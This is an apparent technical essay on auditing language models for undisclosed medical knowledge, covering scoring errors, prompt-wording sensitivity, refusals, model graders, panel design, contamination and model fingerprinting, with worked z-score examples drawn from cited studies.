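Many tests use a short program to find the chosen letter in a model's answer, and the program can miss it. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave small open models school-level science questions under five different prompts. Their scoring program checked only the first character of each answer. When one prompt asked the models to reason first, their answers began with words such as "Let" or "First", and the scores of five models fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Searching the same answers for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered about 94% of the loss, and making each model add a single letter after its reasoning recovered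 all of it.

Smaller failures are harder to notice than a collapse that large, and their rate differs between subjects. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the program found a letter in 87.6% to 94.6% of the answers to MMLU, but in 94.8% to 99.4% of the answers to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Suppose a model gets 80% right in both medicine and another subject, but the program can read 98% of its answers in medicine and only 90% in the other. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the model scores 78% in medicine and 72% in the other subject, a gap of 6 points.

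The reference panel doesn't correct for this, because the failures differ between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists failure rates for many models. The program failed to read 2.6% of Apertus 70B's answers on MMLU and 21.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.1% and 3.6% for Gemma 3 27B. Medical training may also make answers harder to read. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), the unreadable answers came mostly from the two UltraMedical models, mainly on data in languages other than English. Reading failures can therefore hide medical knowledge that a model has, as well as make it appear to have knowledge it lacks.

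Careless writing can also make one half of the pairs harder. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that writing errors in multiple-choice questions tended to lower the average accuracy of ten models. If a pharmacist writes the medical items carefully and the auditor writes the controls hastily, the controls may be harder just because of their wording, and this will affect some models more than others.

### Option order and worked examples

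Shuffling the options changes many individual results for weak models, but not necessarily their overall accuracy. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the five options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Two small models switched between right and wrong on 25% and 30% of the questions, yet their overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Six larger models switched on 0.5% to 6.2%. Much of the switching in the small models was probably due to chance, because they gave five identical answers only 35% to 45% of the time when Ku asked them the same question five times without shuffling.

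Worked examples in the prompt can have much larger effects. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, giving them zero to eight examples. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Model | No examples | One example | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
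| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

A software bug caused some of the low scores for a fourth model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose lowest scores roughly tripled after the bug was fixed. Its score still fell from 0.91 without examples to 0.64 with two. This was one easy task with 200 articles, so the exact figures may not carry over to medical questions. But they show that no number of examples is neutral, since even one example would help some models in a panel and harm others.

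The subject of the examples also matters. Three solved medical questions might show a model how to approach the specialist items without helping it answer the controls. It is safer to put the same examples, on unrelated subjects, before both halves.

### Do medical models beat their base models?

The best evidence that prompts can make a model look like a specialist comes from medicine. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models from other developers with the general models they were based on. Each pair differed only in the extra medical training. Earlier comparisons had often used one prompt for both models, and Jeong and colleagues suspected that it favoured the medical one.

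They chose a prompt for each model separately:

1. Generate ten formats at random that ask the same thing with different headings, spacing and option labels, and add one format written by hand.
2. Draw ten sets of three worked examples.
3. Try all 110 combinations on up to 500 practice questions, and keep the one with the highest accuracy.
4. Use that combination on the test questions.
5. Resample the test questions 10,000 times, and declare a winner only if the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy excludes zero.

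Medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), raised the number of medical models to ten and added questions about real clinical notes. The three new models had already trained on the medical knowledge tests, so the researchers excluded them from those tests, and the paper isn't a fresh replication on medical knowledge. The table gives the paper's results with separately chosen prompts.

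| Questions | Worked examples | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The researchers then repeated the analysis in the more usual way. They chose the prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to the general one, and counted any higher score for the medical model as a win. On knowledge questions without examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

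Part of that rise comes from counting tiny differences as wins. But changing the prompt alone can also reverse a result. With three examples in the prompt and proper confidence intervals, the medical model Clinical Camel won none of its knowledge comparisons and lost 36.4%. When Clinical Camel and the model it was compared with both used the prompt chosen for Clinical Camel, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one of these tests, the two models' preferred formats differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

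Format also accounted for some of the medical models' losses. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to pick one of the option letters, the medical models' losses on knowledge questions without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and their wins rose to 16.9%. Chat templates may explain some of this. A chat template is the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and a model may answer badly under a template it wasn't trained on. BioMedGPT-LM's developers gave few details of the format it expects. When asked about clinical notes, the model often refused or wrote irrelevant text. It lost every comparison without examples, but won half of them when it was forced to choose a letter.

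A medical model can also outscore its base model just by handling the question format better. Clinical Camel was trained partly on conversations, while its base model had never learned to follow instructions. Without worked examples, Clinical Camel won 87.5% of its comparisons with the base model on clinical notes. With three examples, which show even a base model what kind of answer to give, it won none. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only three of the eight tests had notes short enough to leave room for examples. Still, an auditor who compared these two models on medical questions might have mistaken practice at conversation for medical knowledge. The controls should reveal this, since a model that can't follow the format will fail them too.

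Medical training may still be useful. After further training on each knowledge test, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons and lost none, although their average advantage was only 1.6 points. The general models' training data may have included much of the same medical literature. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so a few of the wins could be due to chance.

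### Refusals and disclaimers

If the scoring rule marks answers such as "Please ask your doctor" as wrong, the probe may miss medical knowledge in a suspect model that often answers this way. If the panel models answer this way more often than the suspect does, a suspect with ordinary medical knowledge can look like a specialist.

The suspect model can be flagged mostly because it answers medical questions that the panel models decline, rather than because it knows more medicine. For example, suppose each of the eight panel models declined one medical question in ten and the suspect declined none. If the auditor counted only the questions that the models answered, the panel's average gap would rise from −10 to about −2 and its standard deviation from 4 to about 5. The suspect's z-score would drop from 3 to 0.8.

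Leaving refusals out introduces a different bias, because a model that declines whatever it can't answer will seem more knowledgeable than it is. It makes sense to calculate the z-score with and without refusals and to report the refusal rate for each half. Many fairness audits discard refusals without reporting it, and Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, ask evaluators to state whether they kept refusals, excluded them or scored them separately.

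A correct answer shouldn't lose points because it begins with a disclaimer. But a simple program that searches for phrases such as "I am an AI" may classify it as a refusal, and such phrases can be much more common in one domain than in another. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) used the system prompt to give 16 open models various roles, then asked each model four questions about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. A grading model checked 19,200 responses for any acknowledgement that the speaker was an AI.

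Diep measured whether models disclosed being an AI, not what they knew about finance or medicine. With no role, or in the role of an AI assistant, the models disclosed this in at least 99.8% of responses. They did so in 35.4% of their first answers as financial advisers and 3.8% as neurosurgeons. A program that counted every disclosure as a refusal would have excluded about nine times as many first answers in finance as in medicine, giving medicine an advantage unrelated to knowledge.

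The contrast may not be due to the two professions. Diep tried only one wording for each role, and the neurosurgeon's prompt mentioned renown and 25 years of experience, while the adviser's mentioned helping hundreds of clients. In a separate experiment, adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's prompt raised disclosure over all four questions from 22.7% to 66.6%. That 44-point rise is larger than the average difference between the surgeon and the adviser, which was 36 points. A retailer's system prompt could easily contain a sentence with a comparable effect on medical disclaimers, so the auditor should read a sample of the answers that the program classifies as refusals.

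### When a model does the grading

A language model that marks answers can recognise a correct one in almost any format, which solves most of the problems with programs that read answers. But its marks also depend on the wording of its own instructions.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two small grading models two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two answers. One grader chose the same winner under both sets for eight of ten questions and the other for seven, but ten questions are too few to establish a rate. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) used 3,771 records and found that small changes to the instructions could move its results by 1 to 5 percentage points. One such change was deleting a line that told the grader to start from full marks, though that line is arguably a marking rule rather than just wording. Changing the grader's temperature moved the results by at most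 0.6 points. The instruction changes had a different effect on a second pair of models.

Graders also give inconsistent marks when the instructions stay the same. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items for testing graders, warns that a simple comparison of two wordings mixes this inconsistency with the effect of the wording. The auditor should therefore run the same instructions twice to see how much the marks change by chance.

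No phrasing seems reliably good enough to copy. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), graders at first appeared to agree more when their instructions required a strict output format, but the advantage almost vanished in a set of prompts written specifically to vary that strictness.

A pass mark can turn a small change in score into a different verdict. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to rate how exposed work tasks are to automation. Under reworded instructions, 96% to 98% of the ratings stayed within one level of the original, but only 84% to 89% of the yes-or-no labels stayed the same. An auditor who grades open-ended answers should therefore keep the marks as well as the right-or-wrong verdicts.

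A grader might also reward a professional tone. One model might write that indapamide "reduces renal clearance of lithium", and another that it "makes lithium build up in the body". Both answers are right, but a grader that marks for overall quality may prefer the first. If the suspect has picked up a clinical style from its training, its medical scores would rise without any extra knowledge. None of the grading experiments above varied the tone of the answers, so the size of this effect is unknown. The auditor can measure it by having a pharmacist rewrite 50 plain answers in clinical language and 50 clinical ones in plain language, without changing the facts, and grading both versions. Giving the grader the correct answer and asking only whether the model's answer matches it should reduce the effect of style.

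### How much sensitivity remains

According to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-3's results varied greatly with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of its examples. Dwivedi and Soni cite research showing that the order of the examples alone changed accuracy by up to 30% in some models.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The traditional way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. By that method, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% on the same school science questions across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when a grading model compared Gemma 2's written answers with the correct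 ones.

The ranking of models also became more stable. The table shows how closely the rankings of four open models agreed across templates, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Questions | Probability scoring | Grading model |
|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Elementary science (OpenbookQA) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A carefully written rule-based program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the grading model's, so fixed rules don't necessarily cause the problem.

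The last row is the least reassuring for an auditor. Agreement on the graduate questions was 0.90 with all seven models, but the other three were commercial models that were probably much stronger, so their places in the ranking were easy to reproduce. The 0.50 figure is more relevant to a reference panel, which consists of similar models. People also marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each set. The mark was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the school science questions and 52% of the graduate ones. Specialist items tend to be hard, so wording may affect them more than their paired controls.

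Ku's experiment supports the optimistic view that wording has little effect. Ku gave eight models the admission test with no special instructions, with a detailed prompt casting the model as an expert tutor, or with an instruction to reply with a single letter. On the 1,037 questions, the accuracy of the six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, varied by at most 0.8 points. Most of the six already scored 97% to 99%, which left little room for any prompt to help. The test also measures reasoning and requires no legal knowledge.

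The same study shows that an auditor can easily mistake noise for sensitivity to prompt wording when the question set is small. One of the small models scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts on a set of 77 questions, but 63%, 62% and 63% on the 1,037 questions.

In a less reassuring recent study, Karmakar and Chatterjee compared four prompts on ten small models, after excluding a fifth that had caused scoring errors. The difference between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 5 to 57 points on school science and from 1 to 26 on a harder general test. Some of these differences may also be scoring errors, because the program still read only the first character of each response. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, larger ones were not consistently less sensitive to wording, so a panel matched on size isn't necessarily matched on sensitivity.

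Wording also seems to matter more when there is no fixed answer. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invented alien creatures, and graders scored how far each creature departed from life on Earth. The prompt had six wordings, such as "imagine a creature" and "envision a living being". The correlation between the model rankings from any two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model wrote only ten answers per wording, so chance accounts for some of the disagreement.

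On this evidence, wording alone is unlikely to produce a flag if the suspect and the panel are strong models answering multiple-choice questions and the scoring is sound. The risk is much higher for small models, hard specialist questions and open-ended answers. A cheap customer-service model that gets 80% of the medical items right could well be one of these higher-risk cases.

### Crossing every item with several wordings

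The remedy is to give every item to every model in several wordings. Vladimirova and colleagues used a similar design to test one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for stereotypes. They used four types of request for similar content, such as describing a job applicant or continuing a story. They wrote five paraphrases of each and ran them all under two sampling settings. For the four types of request, the share of answers with stereotyped words in the worst-affected demographic group was 6.5%, 23%, 13% and 4%. An auditor with a 5% threshold would have flagged the model under the first three and cleared it under the fourth. An auditor who had tried only one type would not have known that the verdict depended on that choice, though these requests differ more than paraphrases of one medical question would.

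The panel also has to answer every wording, because the suspect's gaps of +2, −5 and −6 can be interpreted in two different ways. The next table compares these two interpretations, using invented panel averages.

| Wording | Suspect's gap | Panel average, if only the suspect reacts | Suspect's lead | Panel average, if every model reacts | Suspect's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | −10 | 12 | −10 | 12 |
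| Second | −5 | −10 | 5 | −16 | 11 |
| Third | −6 | −10 | 4 | −16 | 10 |
| Average | −3 | −10 | 7 | −14 | 11 |

If the new wordings make the medical items harder for every model, the suspect's lead hardly changes, and with a standard deviation of 4 its z-score is still 2.75. If only the suspect's score drops, its z-score is 1.75, and much of the first result was due to the wording. An auditor who tested the panel on the first wording alone couldn't tell these cases apart.

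To separate the two effects, the auditor can write the gap of model *i* under wording *j* as

*G*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *μ* is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is how far the model lies from that average across all the wordings, and *b*ⱼ is the shift that a wording gives to every model. The remainder, *e*ᵢⱼ, is the model's own reaction to the wording, plus chance variation in its answers. Only *a*ᵢ is evidence of unusual knowledge, and even that includes some luck in the choice of questions.

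The auditor estimates the variance of the remainder from the panel, because the suspect's three gaps, which have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, are too few for a reliable estimate on their own. For each gap in the panel, the auditor subtracts the model's average and the wording's average, then adds back the overall average. The variance is the sum of the squared results divided by (*n* − 1)(*W* − 1), where *n* is the number of panel models and *W* the number of wordings. With eight models and three wordings, the divisor is 14. The auditor can run one wording twice to separate the part of the remainder that is chance from the part that is a real reaction to the wording.

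Averaging over several wordings reduces the panel's spread too. The variance of a model's average gap is

var(*a*) + var(*e*) / *W*

Suppose the panel's variance of 16 under one wording consists of 7 from lasting differences between models and 9 from the remainder. Averaging over three wordings divides the remainder by three, so the variance falls to 7 + 3 = 10, a standard deviation of about 3.2. The suspect's lead of 7 points then gives a z-score of 2.2, up from 1.75. The auditor should therefore recalculate the panel's standard deviation from its averaged gaps.

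With 500 pairs, three wordings and nine models, the full design needs 27,000 answers. Extra wordings don't replace extra questions. The auditor should vary the instructions and option order as well as the questions, and have a specialist check that each version still has the same answer.

Choosing the best prompt for each model, as Jeong and colleagues did, shows what each model can do under favourable conditions, while an average over wordings is closer to what customers will get. The best-prompt method needs separate practice questions and the same number of attempts for every model. If the auditor tried three wordings on the suspect, kept the one that gave +2 and compared it with a panel that had only one attempt, the suspect would have an unfair advantage.

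The auditor should report the gap under each wording next to the average, with the variance from wording on a separate line. Readers can then distinguish a model that leads the panel by about 7 points under every wording from one that leads by 12, 5 or 4 points depending on the wording.

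## When do shared training data mislead?

Even if the suspect leads the panel by about 12 points under every wording, the result can mislead, because a z-score depends on the training data of all nine models, which the auditor rarely knows. The suspect may have learned medicine from ordinary web text, so that the developer had no special dataset to mention. Its training data may have included the probe items. The panel may consist of closely related models, which differ so little that any unrelated model looks unusual. Or the panel may have trained on the same specialist text as the suspect, which hides the suspect's specialist knowledge.

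### Specialist knowledge from ordinary text

Ordinary training mixes contain a good deal of specialist writing. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources behind OLMo 2, whose developers published all its training data. Pretraining used web pages, code, academic papers, mathematical text and Wikipedia, and a later stage added forum questions, instructions and mathematics exercises. None of these is a medical dataset, but the academic papers presumably include many on medicine. If a developer gives academic papers twice the share that competitors do, its model may have a large medical pair gap even though nobody set out to teach it medicine.

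A flag on that model would correctly identify the capability. The auditor would be wrong only to infer that the developer had used a medical training set without disclosing it. Documentation seldom gives enough detail to tell whether a developer did this. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and their sampling proportions, as Islam and Zaman point out, but its report on Llama 3.1 gives only four broad categories of data.

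### Leaked probe items

Leaked items raise a model's score without adding wider knowledge, but it would take many of them to produce a flag as large as the one in the example. An ordinary model that scores 80% on the controls would get about 70% of the 500 medical items right. To reach the suspect's 82%, it would need 60 more correct answers. It would already have answered 70% of the leaked items correctly, so each one adds only 0.3 correct answers on average, and about 200 items would have to leak. In a subfield with 50 items, 20 leaked items would produce the same 12-point increase.

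A developer's check may miss a leak because it usually looks only for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed how to get around this. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief fine-tuning on the copies, models could often complete the original from its opening. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could do this when random tokens had replaced about half the text.

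The researchers built these copies on purpose, but paraphrased exam questions on revision websites might have a weaker version of the same effect. A developer could then truthfully report no overlap between the training data and an exam, even though the model had been trained on paraphrases of the exam's questions.

### A panel of relatives

Suppose that all eight panel models come from one family, for instance because one company trained them on much the same data. Each ordinary model's pair gap is then the sum of the average for all models, a shift shared by its whole family, and a shift of its own. If the family and individual shifts each have a variance of 16, the gaps of two models from the same family have a correlation of 16/32, or 0.5.

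The panel's standard deviation of 4 reflects only the individual shifts, because the family shift is the same for all eight models. The true spread among ordinary models is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7. The panel's mean is also less reliable than it looks, since averaging eight relatives does nothing to remove the shift they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, use a standard formula for this, which they credit to Kish:

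effective number of models = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation. With *n* = 8 and *ρ* = 0.5, the answer is 8/4.5. Eight relatives locate the mean about as well as 1.8 independent models would.

If the suspect comes from another family, the variance of its lead over the panel is 32 from the suspect plus 32/1.8, about 18, from the panel's mean. The standard deviation is √50, about 7.1 points, so a lead of 12 points is only 1.7 standard deviations. With seven degrees of freedom, about one ordinary outsider in 15 would have a lead that large, compared with one in 80 in the calculation for independent models.

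This calculation assumes that all pairs of relatives are equally correlated, that the gaps follow a bell curve, and that the suspect's family is as variable as the panel's. The auditor also has to know the correlation, but can't estimate it from a single family, because comparing the panel's members with each other doesn't show how far the whole family has shifted. If the suspect belongs to the same family as the panel, the shared shift cancels and the original z-score of 3 still applies.

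The next table keeps the suspect's lead at 12 points and spreads the eight models over more families. The suspect always comes from a family outside the panel.

| Families in the panel | Effective number of models | Typical panel standard deviation | z-score the auditor would report | Lead in true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.85 |
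| 4 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 2.00 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few families. The reported score is far too high with one family, but with four it is only slightly above the score that accounts for the relationships.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

The correlation of 0.5 is invented. Published measurements mostly concern mistakes on individual questions, which is a related but different quantity.

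*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark on a specialist domain, found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that benchmark, below the best single model's 90.5%.

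More accurate models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the first set, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure is about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity beyond chance still rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. A panel of strong models from eight companies may therefore be less varied than the number of companies suggests.

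Some models are nearly duplicates of each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An auditor who included both in a panel of eight would effectively have seven models.

However, raw agreement exaggerates the problem for a reference panel. Models may pick the same wrong option because it is tempting or because the answer key is wrong. Both causes affect nearly every model, including the suspect, so their effects largely cancel when the auditor compares the suspect with the panel. A panel becomes too uniform only through tendencies that some models share and others lack.

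Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, came closer to measuring that. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong option on a question. They then calculated how much more often the pair agreed on a wrong answer than these estimates predicted, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average ranged from about 0.09 for pairs whose writing had the least structure in common to 0.17 for pairs with the most. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, partly because the scale also counts questions that only one model missed.

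Results from questions with numerical answers are harder to interpret. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models to estimate quantities such as how many objects fit in a container or how large some little-known total is. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, though it used an unusual measure and 62 tasks.

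In some of these results, belonging to the same family adds surprisingly little to models' agreement on errors. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of models, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, while in the smaller set, sharing a company raised it by 2.2. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't distinguish related pairs from other pairs. So 0.5 is probably a pessimistic guess for models that share only a developer, but several models fine-tuned from one base could easily exceed it.

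### Finding relatives with TokenPrint

An auditor can't rely on names to find out which models are related. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, developed a way to measure the resemblance from what models predict. It works as follows:

1. Give every model the same 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". They cover 13 areas, including science, code, history and Chinese-language knowledge.
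2. For each prompt, record the 20 tokens that the model ranks as the most likely continuations.
3. For each pair of models, divide the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list, and average this over all the prompts.
4. Repeat the comparison with mismatched prompts, and subtract the result.

The mismatched prompts give the null, which is the overlap to expect when the prompts have no subject in common. Two models may both rank "the" highly after almost any prompt, and models with the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, tend to share more such words. Comparing one model's list for France with another's list for the square root of 144 measures only this general overlap. It averaged 0.089 for models with the same tokeniser and 0.054 for the rest.

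The main experiment compared 32 open models from nine developers, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Documents showed how most of them were related. The table gives scores from a layer near the end of each model.

| How the two models are related | Overlap after subtracting the null | Raw overlap | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data, with separate weights | 0.35 | 0.48 | 3 |
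| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.33 | 0.39 | 3 |
| Two sizes within one lineage | 0.28 | 0.38 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.25 | 0.37 | 30 |
| No known link in the documents | 0.17 | 0.22 | 418 |

Models that shared only their training data resembled each other as much as a parent and child did. The three pairs in the first row are all Pythia models, which one organisation trained in the same way, so the shared training method might explain their resemblance. Wu and colleagues therefore added models that other projects had trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile. On final predictions, one model from a separate project and two with a fundamentally different architecture scored 0.43 against Pythia models, the same as Pythia models scored against one another. Four models with a different developer, tokeniser and training recipe scored 0.35, and unrelated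 models scored 0.15.

Similar ability doesn't explain the pattern. After 0.7% of their training, two Pythia models of different sizes already scored 0.25, even though the right answer was among their top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. In a regression on all pairs, models of similar ability resembled each other somewhat more, but a shared lineage still raised the score by 0.10 after controlling for ability and size. Similarity in ability alone identified which models shared a lineage no better than chance.

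TokenPrint is fairly good at telling a shared history from similar competence, but poor at telling whether that history is shared ancestry or shared data. GPT-2 and OPT, which come from different developers but have overlapping training text, had a raw score of 0.40, higher than the 0.31 one fine-tuned model scored against its documented base. Wu and colleagues say that a score alone doesn't show why two models resemble each other. They offer their averages as reference ranges and give no cut-off for individual pairs.

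When building a panel, an auditor hardly needs to know whether two models share a parent or training data. Either way, they are poor substitutes for independent comparisons, so the auditor can group them together. The distinction matters a great deal if someone wants to accuse a developer of copying.

Training a model explicitly to mimic another complicates matters further. *Model Maps* (2026), a framework for documenting where models come from, calls this distillation. Wu and colleagues compared the first words of 13 models' answers with those of DeepSeek-V3. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 agreed with V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the Llama model it was built on. But Qwen3-14B and InternLM, which were not among the distilled models, agreed with V3 on 86% and 85%.

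### What resemblance can't prove

*DISTDNA*, a related tool (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), identifies a model by asking it each of 20 prompts four times, converting the answers into numerical summaries of their meaning, and finding the known model with the most similar spread of answers. With 115 candidates, the closest match was right 81% of the time, and a trained classifier raised this to 90%. Hu and colleagues warn that similar responses alone are not enough evidence to claim that models have copied weights, common training data or shared ancestry.

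The closest match may be wrong when the true source isn't among the candidates. Researchers added a rule to reject poor matches, but when they set it to accept 95% of known models, it also accepted and misidentified 83.5% of unknown ones. A learned rule reduced this to 52.2%. TokenPrint has the same weakness. When Wu and colleagues removed the true parent from the candidates, the top match for all five models they tested was another model from the same developer.

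Different sampling settings can also look like a difference between models. Hu and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's fingerprint slightly more, on average, than switching to another model in its family. An auditor who compares panel models through services with unknown settings could therefore miss a close relationship between two of them.

### Why a flag can't name a dataset

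Even direct tests for particular texts do not reliably show what a model trained on. The most intuitive test is whether the model can complete a passage word for word from its opening. Liu and colleagues examined what a correct completion proves by training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected every 50-token document opening that a model could complete correctly from the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete more than 150,000 of them. They then removed these passages from the data and trained the model again.

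When the researchers removed only exact copies of the passages, the new models could still complete up to 40% of them. When they removed every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could complete about 1%. The completions they traced after the weaker filter had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and most of those left after the stronger filter were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no sign of creative reasoning in either case. A word-for-word completion thus suggests that the model has seen something very similar, but it doesn't identify the document, since a drug's side effects, for example, may appear in nearly the same words in a leaflet, a textbook and many web pages.

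Membership inference tests look for subtler signs that a model trained on a text, most often unusually high probabilities for its words. Earlier evaluations often compared old texts, which the model had seen, with new ones, which it hadn't. A test could then succeed by recognising the date or vocabulary. Shi and colleagues removed these clues as far as they could:

- They drew texts inside and outside OLMo 2's training data from the same sources.
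- They matched them on vocabulary and length, and on quality and date where the data allowed.
- They searched the training data and discarded outside texts that overlapped with it too much.

A classifier that saw only the texts, without the model, then did no better than chance.

When the training texts and outside texts were matched, the best of 18 tests reached an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen outside text, so guessing gives 0.5. The 15 tests that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58. Without matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, in either direction. On mathematical web pages, one test's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31.

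The exception was purpose-built mathematics exercises, on which the more effective tests averaged 0.86. They averaged 0.57 on ordinary mathematical web pages, so the subject doesn't explain the higher score. On academic papers, probably the closest material in the study to medical literature, they averaged 0.50. A curated set of medical questions might be as detectable as the exercises, but Shi and colleagues didn't test one.

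These tests assess one text at a time, and combining weak evidence from many texts might work better. But the auditor would still need a candidate dataset, similar texts that the model had certainly not seen, and in most cases the model's token probabilities. A flag provides none of these because it only summarises right and wrong answers. A model could have learned from many different datasets that indapamide tends to raise lithium levels. The auditor can therefore report that the suspect model is unusually strong on drug interactions, but has no basis for naming the pharmacy records or textbook it learned from.

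### Building a better comparison

The simplest way to avoid a panel of related models is to choose models from several developers, built on several base models. The auditor should first record each candidate's base model, any model it was distilled from and any training text that another model generated. *Model Maps* is meant to document such links. A resemblance score or shared mistakes can then reveal links that the documentation omits. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues that identical failures on easy questions are especially informative, because independent models would rarely share them.

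The auditor then groups related models into clusters and keeps one from each. The smaller panel makes it more likely that an ordinary model will have a large lead. In the illustration above, the chance of a 12-point lead would be about 4% with a panel of eight independent families and about 8% with a panel of four. Alternatively, the auditor can keep all the models but treat each cluster as a single unit when estimating uncertainty. Tieman and Markou did something similar when they resampled their 38 models instead of the 703 pairs, since every model appears in many pairs. This estimate will be rough if there are only three or four clusters.

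Drawing the panel from several model families doesn't help if those families share the suspect's specialist data. Suppose models A, C, E and H in the original panel had trained on the suspect's medical text and gained 12 points each. The panel's mean gap would rise from −10 to −4, its standard deviation would stay at 4, and the suspect's z-score would fall from 3 to 1.5. An outlier check wouldn't reveal this, because the highest of the four would be only 2.0 standard deviations above the other seven models, no more than model D was originally.

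Sharing on this scale is plausible. Shi and colleagues needed models from outside the OLMo family that shared some of its training text, and the two families that met their conditions both used the same large web collection as OLMo 2. The auditor can include one or two models with fully public data in the panel and search that data for specialist text. If those models lack the text and have much lower gaps than the rest of the panel, comparison with the panel may be hiding a specialism. Comparison with a fixed pass mark doesn't depend on the panel.

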